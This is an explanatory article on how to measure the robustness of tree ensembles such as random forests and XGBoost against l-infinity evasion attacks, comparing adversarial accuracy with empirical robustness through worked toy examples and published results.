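# Adversarial accuracy and empirical robustness: two ways to measure how well tree ensembles withstand l-infinity evasion attacks

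## Tree ensembles, evasion attacks and the l-infinity distance

A tree ensemble is a classifier that adds up or averages the outputs of many decision trees. The two common kinds are random forests, which grow their trees independently, and gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. XGBoost is a popular program for training boosted trees. These models do well on tabular data, and Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) note in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* that they remain a prominent choice in health care and finance.

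Tree ensembles are easy to fool with evasion attacks, in which someone changes an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues, in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024), give the example of a bank whose model decides on loans, where adding one month to an applicant's work seniority might be enough to reverse the decision. Researchers report a model's resistance to such changes in two ways, both of which use the l-infinity distance to measure the size of a change. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test points that the model classifies correctly under every change up to a fixed size. Empirical robustness is the average size of the smallest change that makes the model err.

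### Leaves are boxes

Each internal node of a decision tree compares one feature of the input with a fixed threshold. The input goes to one child node if the feature is below the threshold and to the other if it is not. This repeats until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a number. With two classes, the ensemble adds the numbers from all its trees, and the sign of the sum determines the predicted class. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, point out that this form covers both random forests and boosted trees.

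Take a toy loan model with two features, income and seniority, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and two trees:

- Tree A: if income is below 0.5, the leaf value is −2. Otherwise the value is +3 for seniority below 0.8 and +1 for seniority of 0.8 or more.
- Tree B: if seniority is below 0.4, the leaf value is −2. Otherwise the value is −1 for income below 0.2 and +3 for income of 0.2 or more.

An applicant with income 0.56 and seniority 0.45 gets +3 from each tree. The sum is +6, and the model approves the loan.

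Every test on the way to a leaf cuts the range of one feature, so the inputs that end in a given leaf fill a box with sides parallel to the axes. With $d$ features, the box is a product of intervals, $B = (l_1, r_1] \times \dots \times (l_d, r_d]$, some of which may extend to infinity. (Whether an interval includes its left or its right end depends on how the software writes the test.) In an ensemble, an input falls into one leaf per tree, and the score is constant wherever those leaves' boxes overlap. The overlap of boxes is again a box. The toy model has nine pairs of leaves, but three of them cannot occur, since no income is both below 0.2 and at least 0.5, and no seniority is both below 0.4 and at least 0.8. Six boxes remain:

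| Income | Seniority | Score (A + B) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 0.4 or more | −2 − 1 = −3 | deny |
| below 0.5 | below 0.4 | −2 − 2 = −4 | deny |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.4 or more | −2 + 3 = +1 | approve |
| 0.5 or more | below 0.4 | +3 − 2 = +1 | approve |
| 0.5 or more | 0.4 to 0.8 | +3 + 3 = +6 | approve |
| 0.5 or more | 0.8 or more | +1 + 3 = +4 | approve |

The score is constant inside a box and jumps at the edges, sometimes by a large amount. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained an XGBoost model on a public dataset to estimate whether a breast mass is malignant. They raised the average number of concave points in the cell outlines through a tiny range and held every other feature fixed. The predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and then rose sharply again. Three oncologists independently confirmed that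 this was an anomaly of the model.

The usual attack on a neural network computes the slope of the score and steps in the direction where the wrong class gains. This staircase shape rules that out, because the slope of a tree ensemble is zero inside every box and undefined at the edges. An attacker therefore has to search for one leaf from every tree such that the boxes overlap, the sum has the wrong sign and the overlap lies close to the original input. Most of the XGBoost models that Cascioli and colleagues attacked had 50 trees of depth six, so up to 64 leaves per tree and about 10<sup>90</sup> combinations. Most of those combinations are impossible, like three of the nine in the toy model, but the attacker has to find out which ones as part of the search.

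### The attacker and the budget

The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the stage of the model's life cycle they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The attacker in this literature acts after training, tries to cause any misclassification, can change feature values within a limit, and knows everything about the model. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, place no limit on the attacker's information because they want a worst case that depends only on the model, and an attacker who knows less can do no better. They also let the attacker edit the features directly, whereas a real spammer has to write a message that produces the desired feature values and may fail.

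An adversarial example is the altered input that results: close to an input that the model classifies correctly, yet in the wrong class. "Close" needs a distance. The l-infinity distance between an input $x$ and its altered version $x'$ is the largest change made to any single feature:

$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|$$

The budget, usually written $\varepsilon$, is the largest l-infinity distance that the attacker may use. The attacker may change every feature by up to that much at once. Suppose the budget is 0.07 for the loan applicant with income 0.56 and seniority 0.45. Lowering only income to 0.49 changes tree A's value to −2, and lowering only seniority to 0.39 changes tree B's value to −2. In either case the sum is still +1 and the model approves the loan. Making both changes gives a sum of −4, and the model denies it. The l-infinity distance of the combined change is 0.07,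 the larger of 0.07 and 0.06, so the attack is within the budget, but a test that changed one feature at a time would miss it.

Other distances measure the same change differently. The l0 distance counts the altered features (two here), the l1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes (0.13), and the l2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. The l-infinity distance is convenient for trees. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *On $\ell_p$-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* that it lets each feature change independently of the rest, and that each node of a tree tests only one feature. The region open to the attacker is a box, and checking whether it touches a leaf's box takes one comparison of intervals per feature.

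The l-infinity distance is convenient, but a model that resists attacks under one distance can still be easy to evade under another. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a boosted model on adversarial examples with few altered features, and it became very hard to evade under l0. Under l1, l2 and l-infinity, it was markedly easier to evade than the ordinary boosted model.

The budget also has to be small enough that changes within it don't alter the true class, which is not always so. Chandra and colleagues checked a published tree ensemble around 2,200 test points and found 258 where a change within the budget switched the prediction. In 35 of these cases, the nearby training points had both labels, so a switch somewhere nearby was expected. In 137, the nearby training points all had the same label, so the switch looks like a fault of the model. The other 86 had too few training points nearby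 to judge.

### Putting features on one scale

A single budget for all features is meaningful only if the features share a scale. With income in euros and seniority in years, a budget of 1 would let the attacker change income by one euro and seniority by a whole year. The usual remedy is to map each feature's range onto the interval from 0 to 1. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) assumes this scaling throughout and also requires the altered input to stay within that interval. If incomes run from 0 to 200,000 euros and seniority from 0 to 40 years, a budget of 0.05 allows changes of up to 10,000 euros and two years. The extra month of seniority in the bank example is a change of about 0.002.

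Scaling mistakes are easy to miss because they don't affect the model's accuracy. Rescaling a feature also rescales the tree's thresholds, so the predictions stay the same while the distances change. A single applicant with an income of two million euros can make the income range ten times as long, so that a budget of 0.05 allows a change of 100,000 euros instead of 10,000. Two teams that scale their features differently could therefore report different robustness for what is in effect the same model.

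Categorical features pose a worse problem for the l-infinity distance. Gerlach and colleagues number the categories of each such feature in order, and they acknowledge that this puts categories that should be equally far apart at varying distances. If four marital statuses become 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the first and last are three times as far apart as the first and second, for no reason. A tree may also place its threshold at 1/6, and an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can then cross it by moving from 0 to 0.2, a value that corresponds to no marital status. Kantchelian and colleagues remark that the smallest genuine change to a yes-or-no feature is always 1, and Cascioli and colleagues consider the l-infinity distance meaningless on fully categorical data. Andriushchenko and Hein restrict themselves to continuous features. An evaluator with mixed data should at least say which features the attacker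 could change, and how.

Even on a common scale, the budgets in use differ widely. For XGBoost models, Cascioli and colleagues allowed 0.3 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 0.04 on a web-spam dataset. Gerlach and colleagues criticize such budgets as having so far been chosen arbitrarily. For each of six datasets, they set the budget so that an attack would change about a tenth of an ordinary random forest's correct predictions. The resulting budgets ranged from 0.00015 to 0.06.

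### The nearest adversarial distance

Without a budget, one can ask how far a given test point is from trouble. For a test point $x$ with true class $y$ and a model $f$, the nearest adversarial distance is

$$r(x) = \min_{x'} \|x' - x\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \neq y$$

This distance is also called the robustness radius or pointwise robustness. It is zero if the model already misclassifies $x$, because no change is needed. Kantchelian and colleagues instead require that $f(x')$ differ from $f(x)$. The two conditions are equivalent when $x is correctly classified. When $x$ is misclassified, theirs gives the distance to a change of prediction, which may well be a correction, so anyone using software built on their condition has to set those distances to zero by hand.

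Because the model is constant on boxes, $r(x)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest box with the wrong class. The distance to a box is the largest gap, across all features, between the point and the box's interval, where the gap is zero if the point is inside the interval. The toy model has two boxes that deny the loan. One requires income below 0.5 and seniority below 0.4, so the applicant at (0.56, 0.45) has gaps of 0.06 and 0.05, and the distance is 0.06. The other requires income below 0.2, a gap of 0.36, so the nearest adversarial distance is 0.06.

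No adversarial example sits at exactly 0.06, since an income of 0.50 is not below 0.5. The attacker can approach this minimum but not reach it. Kantchelian and colleagues handle this by adding a guard value of 0.0001, about the size of their solver's numerical tolerance. This value is negligible for pixels that run from 0 to 1, but it would use up two thirds of the 0.00015 budget that Gerlach and colleagues fitted for a fraud-detection dataset.

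Classifiers with similar accuracy can differ in how easy they are to evade, and these distances measure that difference. Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier to tell a handwritten 2 from a 6. A boosted ensemble, a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine each had a test error of 0.20 or 0.25 per cent. On a hundred images that every classifier got right, the two tree ensembles were the easiest to evade under all four distances.

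For a single tree, Chen and colleagues show that $r(x)$ can be found in time proportional to the size of the tree, by checking every leaf with the wrong class and keeping the closest. For an ensemble, Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard by a reduction from 3-SAT. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment makes every clause in a list true, where each clause joins three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or". Let each variable be a feature, with values above 0.5 meaning "true", and turn each of the $m$ clauses into a small tree. One path through that tree corresponds to the clause being false, and its leaf gets the value $-m$. All other leaves get $+1$. If every clause is true, the ensemble's score is $+m$. If even one is false, the score is at most $-m + (m-1) = -1$. So the ensemble gives a positive score somewhere if and only if the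 clauses can all be true together. Deciding whether an input of the other class exists at any distance is therefore already as hard as 3-SAT.

No method can quickly find the distance to the nearest adversarial example for every tree ensemble unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Checking whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed budget is also hard, because repeating a fast check at different budgets would quickly narrow down the distance.

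The hardness result concerns the worst case, and Kantchelian and colleagues allow that the ensembles people train in practice may be easy to evade. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) describes a restricted class, large-spread ensembles, that can be checked in polynomial time. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) describes the hardness result as extending to ensembles of stumps, which are trees with a single test, but Wang and colleagues proved that extension for distances such as l1 and l2. Under l-infinity, each feature can be treated separately, and Andriushchenko and Hein use this to solve stump ensembles exactly.

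Running times vary widely for ordinary ensembles. Cascioli and colleagues ran an exact attack on random forests, which they had to cut to 25 trees to keep the computation manageable. The attack took 26 minutes for ten thousand test points on one dataset, but had not finished after six hours on two of the ten datasets. Kantchelian and colleagues' solver ran for more than a day on the boosted model they had hardened. Evaluators of large ensembles therefore often settle for bounds. An attack that may miss closer examples gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and an incomplete verifier gives a lower bound.

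Suppose an evaluator has computed the l-infinity distance for each of ten thousand test points. Some distances are zero, many may be tiny, and a few may be large. Someone who has to choose between two models, or decide whether one is fit for use, wants a single figure, so the evaluator must decide which figure to report.

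## The two metrics defined and worked on a small ensemble

An evaluator can turn a list of distances into a single number by counting, which gives adversarial accuracy, or by averaging, which gives empirical robustness.

### Adversarial accuracy

Take a model $f$, a budget $\varepsilon$ and $n$ test points $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with true classes $y_1, \dots, y_n$. Adversarial accuracy is

$$\mathrm{AA}_\varepsilon(f) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\, i : f(x') = y_i \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

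where # stands for "the number of". The unchanged input is itself one of the $x'$, so a point that the model already misclassifies never counts. With a budget of zero, adversarial accuracy is ordinary accuracy, and it can only fall or stay level as the budget grows.

Vos and Verwer (2020), in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, use adversarial accuracy to test GROOT, their algorithm for training robust trees. For each test point, they check which leaves of the tree the attacker can reach within the budget. If any reachable leaf predicts a class other than the true one, they count the point as misclassified. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test points still classified correctly. The version they published in 2021 also reports adversarial accuracy for ensembles.

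Their preprint mistakenly describes adversarial accuracy as "equivalently the success rate of an attacker", when it is one minus that rate. The results make the intended meaning clear. On a breast-cancer dataset with a budget of 0.1, an ordinary decision tree had an adversarial accuracy of 34.1 per cent and a robust GROOT tree had 92.6 per cent. If these were the attacker's success rates, the robust tree would be much easier to attack than the ordinary one.

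Adversarial accuracy equals one minus the attack's success rate only if points the model already misclassified count as successes, as in Vos and Verwer's check. If an evaluator measures the success rate only over correctly classified points, adversarial accuracy is the model's accuracy times one minus that rate.

### Empirical robustness

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, define empirical robustness for a given attack. If the attack turns the input $x_i$ into the adversarial example $\tilde{x}_i$, the empirical robustness at that point is the l-infinity distance between them. The figure for the whole model is the average over a set $C$ of correctly classified test points:

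$$\mathrm{ER}(f) = \frac{1}{|C|} \sum_{i \in C} \|\tilde{x}_i - x_i\|_\infty$$

Yang and colleagues draw 100 such points at random for each classifier, a number they chose to balance running time against thoroughness. They leave out misclassified points so they can compare classifiers with different accuracies, but this has side effects when two models misclassify different points.

With an exact attack, the formula gives the average of the nearest adversarial distances $r(x_i)$. A weaker attack makes the same model look more robust. Yang and colleagues ran three attacks on a decision tree trained on covtype, a forest cover dataset. The empirical robustness was 0.254 with an older heuristic attack, 0.083 with an attack that only queries the model's predictions, and 0.051 with the exact attack.

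They could not run an exact attack on their random forests. Their own approximate attack found closer adversarial examples than the query-only attack on five of nine datasets, but did no better on the other four. An evaluator who cannot run an exact attack can run both of these and keep the smaller distance for each point.

Vos and Verwer write that they decided against average distance because it assumes an attacker can change features arbitrarily and with equal ease. The first half of this objection has some force, because an average includes points whose nearest adversarial example is farther away than any real attacker could go, and those points may contribute most of the total. The second half applies equally to adversarial accuracy with a single limit for all features, which Vos and Verwer used in their experiments. GROOT does accept a separate limit for each feature, and even features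 that can only increase. Adversarial accuracy can use such limits unchanged, whereas average distance would first need a new definition of distance.

### Three stumps and four test points

A small ensemble shows both calculations in full. It adds up three stumps, and a positive score means class +1:

- If $x_1$ is below 0.40, the value is −2. Otherwise it is +2.
- If $x_2$ is below 0.60, the value is −1. Otherwise it is +1.
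- If $x_1$ is below 0.70, the value is −1.5. Otherwise it is +1.5.

Two of the stumps test the same feature, so the thresholds cut the plane into six boxes with these scores:

| | $x_1$ below 0.40 | $x_1$ from 0.40 to 0.70 | $x_1$ 0.70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2$ 0.60 or more | −2.5 | +1.5 | +4.5 |
| $x_2$ below 0.60 | −4.5 | −0.5 | +2.5 |

Point A is at (0.80, 0.70), belongs to class +1 and has a score of +4.5. Lowering only $x_1$ to just under 0.70 leaves a score of +1.5, and lowering only $x_2$ to just under 0.60 leaves +2.5. Lowering both gives −0.5, which is the wrong class. Each change is 0.10, so the nearest adversarial distance is 0.10.

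Point B is at (0.45, 0.90), also in class +1, with a score of +1.5. The ensemble misclassifies it once $x_1$ drops below 0.40, a distance of 0.05.

Point C is at (0.10, 0.20), belongs to class −1 and has a score of −4.5. To reach the nearest box with a positive score, $x_1$ must rise by 0.30 and $x_2$ by 0.40, so the distance is 0.40.

Point D is at (0.30, 0.95) and belongs to class +1, but its score is −2.5. The model already misclassifies it, so the distance is 0.

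| Point | True class | Score | Nearest adversarial distance | Safe at budget 0.07 | Safe at budget 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.80, 0.70) | +1 | +4.5 | 0.10 | yes | no |
| B (0.45, 0.90) | +1 | +1.5 | 0.05 | no | no |
| C (0.10, 0.20) | −1 | −4.5 | 0.40 | yes | yes |
| D (0.30, 0.95) | +1 | −2.5 | 0 | no | no |

The model classifies three of the four points correctly, so its accuracy is 75 per cent. Adversarial accuracy is 50 per cent at a budget of 0.07 and 25 per cent at 0.20. Empirical robustness over the three correctly classified points is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.40) / 3, or about 0.183. Including D with a distance of zero lowers the average to 0.55 / 4 = 0.1375. Point C contributes 0.40 of the 0.55, so it largely determines both averages.

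Now suppose the evaluator uses a weak attack that changes only one feature at a time. For B, it still finds the distance of 0.05. But it has to lower $x_1$ to just under 0.40 for A, a change of 0.40, and raise $x_1$ to 0.70 for C, a change of 0.60. The measured empirical robustness is 0.35, almost twice the true value, and the measured adversarial accuracy at a budget of 0.20 is 50 per cent instead of 25.

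Once the exact distances are known, we can find adversarial accuracy at any other budget by counting the points that withstand it. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, point this out for their attack on neural networks, which looks for the smallest successful change and so gives robust accuracy at every threshold in a single run. In the example, adversarial accuracy is 75 per cent for budgets below 0.05, 50 per cent between 0.05 and 0.10, 25 per cent between 0.10 and 0.40, and zero above 0.40. The area under these steps is 0.1375, which equals the average distance over all four points.

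### Budgets that fall exactly on a threshold

The ranges above leave out the budgets 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, where the result depends on how the evaluator treats ties. With a budget of exactly 0.10, the attacker can move A to (0.70, 0.60). Neither coordinate is below its threshold, so the score is still +4.5, A is safe, and adversarial accuracy is 50 per cent. An evaluator who instead counts every point whose distance is at most the budget as lost gets 25 per cent, because A's distance is 0.10.

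Andriushchenko and Hein use both rules. Their robust test error counts a point as an error if the smallest successful change is no larger than the budget. To check an ensemble of stumps, however, they compute the worst score within the budget and call the point robust if that score still favours the true class. The two rules disagree on point A at a budget of 0.10 because the smallest change is a limit that no adversarial example attains.

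Point C behaves differently because its attacker has to move upwards. At (0.50, 0.60), both features have reached their new boxes and the score is +1.5, so there is an adversarial example at a distance of exactly 0.40. With a budget of 0.40, the attack on C therefore succeeds and adversarial accuracy is zero. Cascioli and colleagues require the distance to be strictly smaller than the limit, so under their rule the attack fails and adversarial accuracy is 25 per cent.

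Ties are rare when features take arbitrary decimal values, but they can be common in rounded data. Greyscale images store each pixel as a multiple of 1/255. If a tree places its thresholds midway between neighbouring pixel values, the distance from a pixel to a threshold is always an odd multiple of 1/510. The budget of 0.3 that researchers often use for handwritten digits is exactly 153/510, so many distances can equal it. Floating-point rounding may then determine whether a point counts as safe. A simple precaution is to compute adversarial accuracy slightly below and above the chosen budget and see whether it changes.

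### True labels, predicted labels and misclassified points

The model misclassifies point D, and raising $x_1$ from 0.30 to 0.40 corrects the mistake. Software that follows Kantchelian and colleagues' condition and looks for any change of prediction therefore returns a distance of 0.10 for D instead of zero.

Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, define the robustness radius in the same way. They then define two shares. The robustness at radius $r$ is the probability that an input drawn from the data distribution has a robustness radius of at least $r$, whatever its true class. The astuteness at radius $r$ is the probability that the input has such a radius and that the model also classifies it correctly:

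$$\mathrm{Ast}(f, r) = \Pr\big(\rho(f, x) \ge r \text{ and } f(x) = y\big)$$

Here $\rho(f, x)$ is the robustness radius. If the four points are the whole distribution, the robustness at radius 0.07 is 75 per cent (A, C and D) and the astuteness is 50 per cent (A and C). D counts as robust because the model keeps misclassifying it under small changes.

A model that denies every loan shows why the true label matters. No change to an application alters its prediction, so its robustness is 100 per cent at every radius, but its astuteness is only the share of applicants who should be denied. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri argue that astuteness is the better measure for anyone who wants a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Empirical robustness has no finite value for this model, because the correctly denied applicants have no adversarial examples and their distances to the nearest one are therefore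 infinite.

Some software leaves misclassified points out of adversarial accuracy too. Holistic AI, a library of metrics for machine-learning models, divides the number of points that stay correct under attack by the number that were correct beforehand. In the example, this gives two out of three, or 67 per cent, at a budget of 0.07. Multiplying that by the original accuracy of 75 per cent gives the adversarial accuracy over all four points, 50 per cent.

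The choice of points and labels changes both metrics, even though the model and the attack are the same:

| Points and label used | Share safe at 0.07 | Share safe at 0.20 | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four points, true label | 50% | 25% | 0.1375 |
| Three correctly classified points | 67% | 33% | 0.183 |
| All four points, predicted label | 75% | 25% | 0.1625 |

By the definitions above, adversarial accuracy comes from the first row and empirical robustness from the second. A report that gives both should also state the ordinary accuracy, because without it a reader can't tell how many points the average leaves out.

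### Names in the literature

*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn et al., 2023), a survey of how training data affects robustness, divides robustness measures into two groups. Error-rate-based measures fix the size of the change to the input and record how often the model errs. Radius-based measures record the smallest change that produces an error. Adversarial accuracy is an error-rate-based measure, and empirical robustness is a radius-based one.

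Robust accuracy is usually another name for adversarial accuracy. Robust test error is one minus adversarial accuracy, so the 12.5 per cent that Andriushchenko and Hein report for boosted trees on handwritten digits at a budget of 0.3 is an adversarial accuracy of 87.5 per cent. Astuteness is defined over the whole data distribution, and adversarial accuracy on a test set estimates it, apart from the treatment of ties. Yang and colleagues also use astuteness as a training goal and derive the classifier that maximizes it at a given radius.

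Xiong and colleagues describe adversarial risk as the probability of finding an adversarial example within a set distance of a real input. Whether this equals one minus adversarial accuracy depends on how an adversarial example is defined. Cascioli and colleagues count one only if the model classifies the original input correctly. At a budget of 0.07, only B then has an adversarial example, so the risk is 25 per cent. Under this definition, adversarial accuracy is the model's ordinary accuracy minus the risk, which here is 75 minus 25, or 50 per cent. Subtracting the risk from one would give 75 per cent instead.

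Researchers who work on neural networks often use "empirical robustness" in a different sense, to mean robustness inferred from failed attacks rather than proved. In this sense, an adversarial accuracy of 80 per cent is "empirical" if it comes from an attack and "provable" if it comes from a verifier. Andriushchenko and Hein use the term this way when they warn that a model may appear robust only because it hides the slope that the attack relies on. The warning applies fully to tree ensembles, because their zero slope stops such an attack and a careless evaluator could mistake the attack's failure for perfect robustness.

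A third meaning comes from software. The documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* module, part of an open-source Python library, describes its function `empirical_robustness` as equivalent to computing the minimal perturbation that an attacker needs. But the toolbox divides the size of each change by the size of the original input, and it averages only over the points where the attack changed the prediction:

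$$\frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} \frac{\|\tilde{x}_i - x_i\|_p}{\|x_i\|_p}$$

Here $I$ is the set of successful attacks. The norm $p$ is the attack's norm if it has one and the Euclidean norm otherwise, so an evaluator who wants l-infinity should check which norm is being used.

With the l-infinity norm and an exact attack, the four points give 0.10/0.80, 0.05/0.90, 0.40/0.20 and 0.10/0.95. The average is about 0.57, three times the 0.183 from Yang and colleagues' definition and larger than any of the four distances. Most of that average comes from point C, whose largest feature value is only 0.20. Dividing by the size of the input may make sense for images of similar brightness, but in tabular data a small feature value may mean that an applicant has a low income. The division makes the model look more robust for that applicant than for a richer one at the same distance.

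The same module has a separate verifier for tree ensembles, which follows Chen and colleagues' method and uses the l-infinity distance by default. It returns an average lower bound on the distances and the share of points it could not verify at a given budget. These two outputs are much closer to empirical robustness and adversarial accuracy, as defined here, than the output of the function named "empirical robustness" is.

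## How the two metrics are related and when they disagree

Adversarial accuracy and empirical robustness summarize the same list of nearest adversarial distances. Their link is easiest to see on the robustness curve, which plots adversarial accuracy against the budget. The curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and steps down each time the budget passes another test point's nearest adversarial distance.

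*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed replacing scores at a single budget with such curves. It plots the share of errors, so its curve rises as the budget grows, while the one described here falls. It also defines a margin curve, which uses the predicted label instead of the true one.

### The area under the curve

Adversarial accuracy at a given budget is the height of the curve at that budget. The average distance is the area under the whole curve. To see why, set $r_i = 0$ for every misclassified point and write the curve as a sum over the $n$ test points:

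$$\mathrm{AA}_\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[r_i > \varepsilon]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one if the condition holds and zero if it doesn't. Each point therefore contributes a block of height $1/n$ that runs from a budget of zero to a budget of $r_i$. The area of that block is $r_i/n$, and adding up the blocks gives

$$\int_0^\infty \mathrm{AA}_\varepsilon \, d\varepsilon = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i = m$$

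The treatment of ties makes no difference here, because it changes the height only at isolated budgets.

This is why the area in the three-stump example matched the average of 0.1375. Dividing 0.1375 by the ordinary accuracy of 0.75 gives the empirical robustness of 0.183. For any model, $m$ is its accuracy times its empirical robustness.

If all features lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts at least two classes in that range, no distance can exceed 1. The average $m$ then equals adversarial accuracy averaged over all budgets from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.9 counts as much as one of 0.01.

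### What one number says about the other

If a paper gives only the average distance $m$, a reader can still find an upper bound on the adversarial accuracy at a budget $\varepsilon$. Every point that is safe at this budget has a distance of at least $\varepsilon$, so the safe points contribute at least $\varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{AA}_\varepsilon$ to $m$. Adversarial accuracy is therefore at most $m/\varepsilon$, by Markov's inequality.

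A lower bound needs the assumption that no distance exceeds 1. Safe points then contribute at most 1 each and all other points at most $\varepsilon$ each, so $m \le \mathrm{AA}_\varepsilon + \varepsilon(1 - \mathrm{AA}_\varepsilon)$. Rearranging this and adding the upper bound gives

$$\frac{m - \varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon} \;\le\; \mathrm{AA}_\varepsilon \;\le\; \frac{m}{\varepsilon}$$

A reader who has only the empirical robustness over correctly classified points must multiply it by the accuracy first.

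These bounds are very loose. The upper bound is above 100 per cent whenever the budget is smaller than $m$, and the lower bound is negative whenever the budget is larger, so at most one of them is informative at any given budget. For the three-stump ensemble at a budget of 0.07, the lower bound is 7 per cent and the true value is 50 per cent. At 0.20, the upper bound is 69 per cent and the true value is 25 per cent.

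Adversarial accuracy cannot be calculated from empirical robustness alone, because very different models can have the same average distance. For example, a model with every point at a distance of 0.10 has an adversarial accuracy of 100 per cent against an attacker with a budget slightly above 0.05. A model with about 5 per cent of its points at a distance of 1 and the rest at 0.05 has the same average, but the same attacker defeats it on about 95 per cent of the points.

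It is just as hard to infer the average distance from adversarial accuracy. Andriushchenko and Hein's boosted trees for handwritten digits have an adversarial accuracy of 87.5 per cent at a budget of 0.3, but their average distance could be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.91.

### Two models that trade places

Adversarial accuracy and average distance can therefore rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose models P and Q both classify the same ten test points correctly. All of P's distances are 0.12. Q has six distances of 0.02 and four of 0.60.

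| | Model P | Model Q | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.12 | 0.252 | Q |
| Median distance | 0.12 | 0.02 | P |
| Adversarial accuracy at 0.1 | 100% | 40% | P |
| Adversarial accuracy at 0.2 | 0% | 40% | Q |

The two curves cross at a budget of 0.12. Between 0.02 and 0.12, P is ahead by 60 percentage points, an area of 0.06. Between 0.12 and 0.60, Q is ahead by 40 points, an area of 0.192. The difference between these areas, 0.132, equals the difference between the two means. Q has the higher mean because its smaller lead extends over almost five times as wide a range of budgets.

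If two models' adversarial accuracy curves don't cross, the model with the higher curve has at least as high an average over all points, because that average is the area under the curve. But it can have lower empirical robustness, which is the area divided by the model's own accuracy. Suppose one model classifies ten points correctly, five at a distance of 0.20 and five at 0.05. A second model has the same five distances of 0.20 but misclassifies the other five points. The second model's adversarial accuracy is never higher at any budget, but its empirical robustness is 0.20, while the first model's is 0.125.

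Two classifiers' curves can cross any number of times. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers where one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and less robust at every budget on the second.

Both classifiers in their proof are decision stumps on a single feature, one with its threshold at $-d$ and the other at $+d$. All points of class 0 lie below $-d$ and all points of class 1 lie above $+d$, so both stumps are perfectly accurate. With a budget of at most $d$, an attacker can push only class-0 points across the lower threshold and only class-1 points across the upper one. Each stump's curve therefore depends on a different set of points, and the two sets can be spaced so that the curves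 overtake each other repeatedly.

The ranking of trained models can also change with the attack budget. Risse and colleagues compared four robustly trained neural networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The network trained on adversarial examples had the highest adversarial accuracy at a budget of 1/255, with 62 per cent. It was third at 4/255 and last at 8/255, where it had 8 per cent and the best network had 27 per cent.

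It is less clear how common such reversals are. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested 30 image classifiers and report that changing the l-infinity budget moved each of the ten trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, by at least two places in the ranking. They found only one pair whose l-infinity curves cross above the benchmark's usual budget, so most of the reordering probably happens below it.

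Both studies attacked neural networks, so their curves may be too high by an unknown amount. An apparent crossing could also mean that the attack works better on one network than on the other. Exact distances rule this out, and an evaluator can often compute them for tree ensembles of moderate size.

### Whether distances beyond the budget should count

Q owes its high mean to four points that are far from any adversarial example. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, argue that such distances should not count. They define two statistics for a given budget, where $\rho(x)$ is the l-infinity distance from $x$ to the nearest change of prediction:

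$$\phi(f, \varepsilon) = \Pr\big(\rho(x) \le \varepsilon\big) \qquad\qquad \mu(f, \varepsilon) = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(x) \mid \rho(x) \le \varepsilon\big]$$

The adversarial frequency $\phi$ is the share of inputs whose prediction an attacker can change within the budget. If the model classifies every point correctly, $\phi$ equals one minus adversarial accuracy, apart from ties. The adversarial severity $\mu$ is the average distance from these vulnerable inputs to the nearest point with a different prediction. Despite the name, a small value is bad, because tiny changes are enough to alter the prediction.

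Bastani and colleagues treat the budget as the size of change that should not affect how a person labels an image. They set it at 20 on the pixel scale from 0 to 255, or about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that once a model withstands every change of that size at some input, it doesn't matter how much more it could withstand there. They usually consider frequency more important than severity, because a model with a low frequency is robust most of the time. Severity then distinguishes models with similar frequencies.

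With a budget of 0.1, this reasoning works well on P and Q. P's frequency is zero and Q's is 60 per cent. Q's four distant points would be just as safe at a distance of 0.11 as at 0.60, yet they contribute 0.24 of its mean of 0.252. Someone who faces this attacker should choose P, but the mean would lead them to choose Q.

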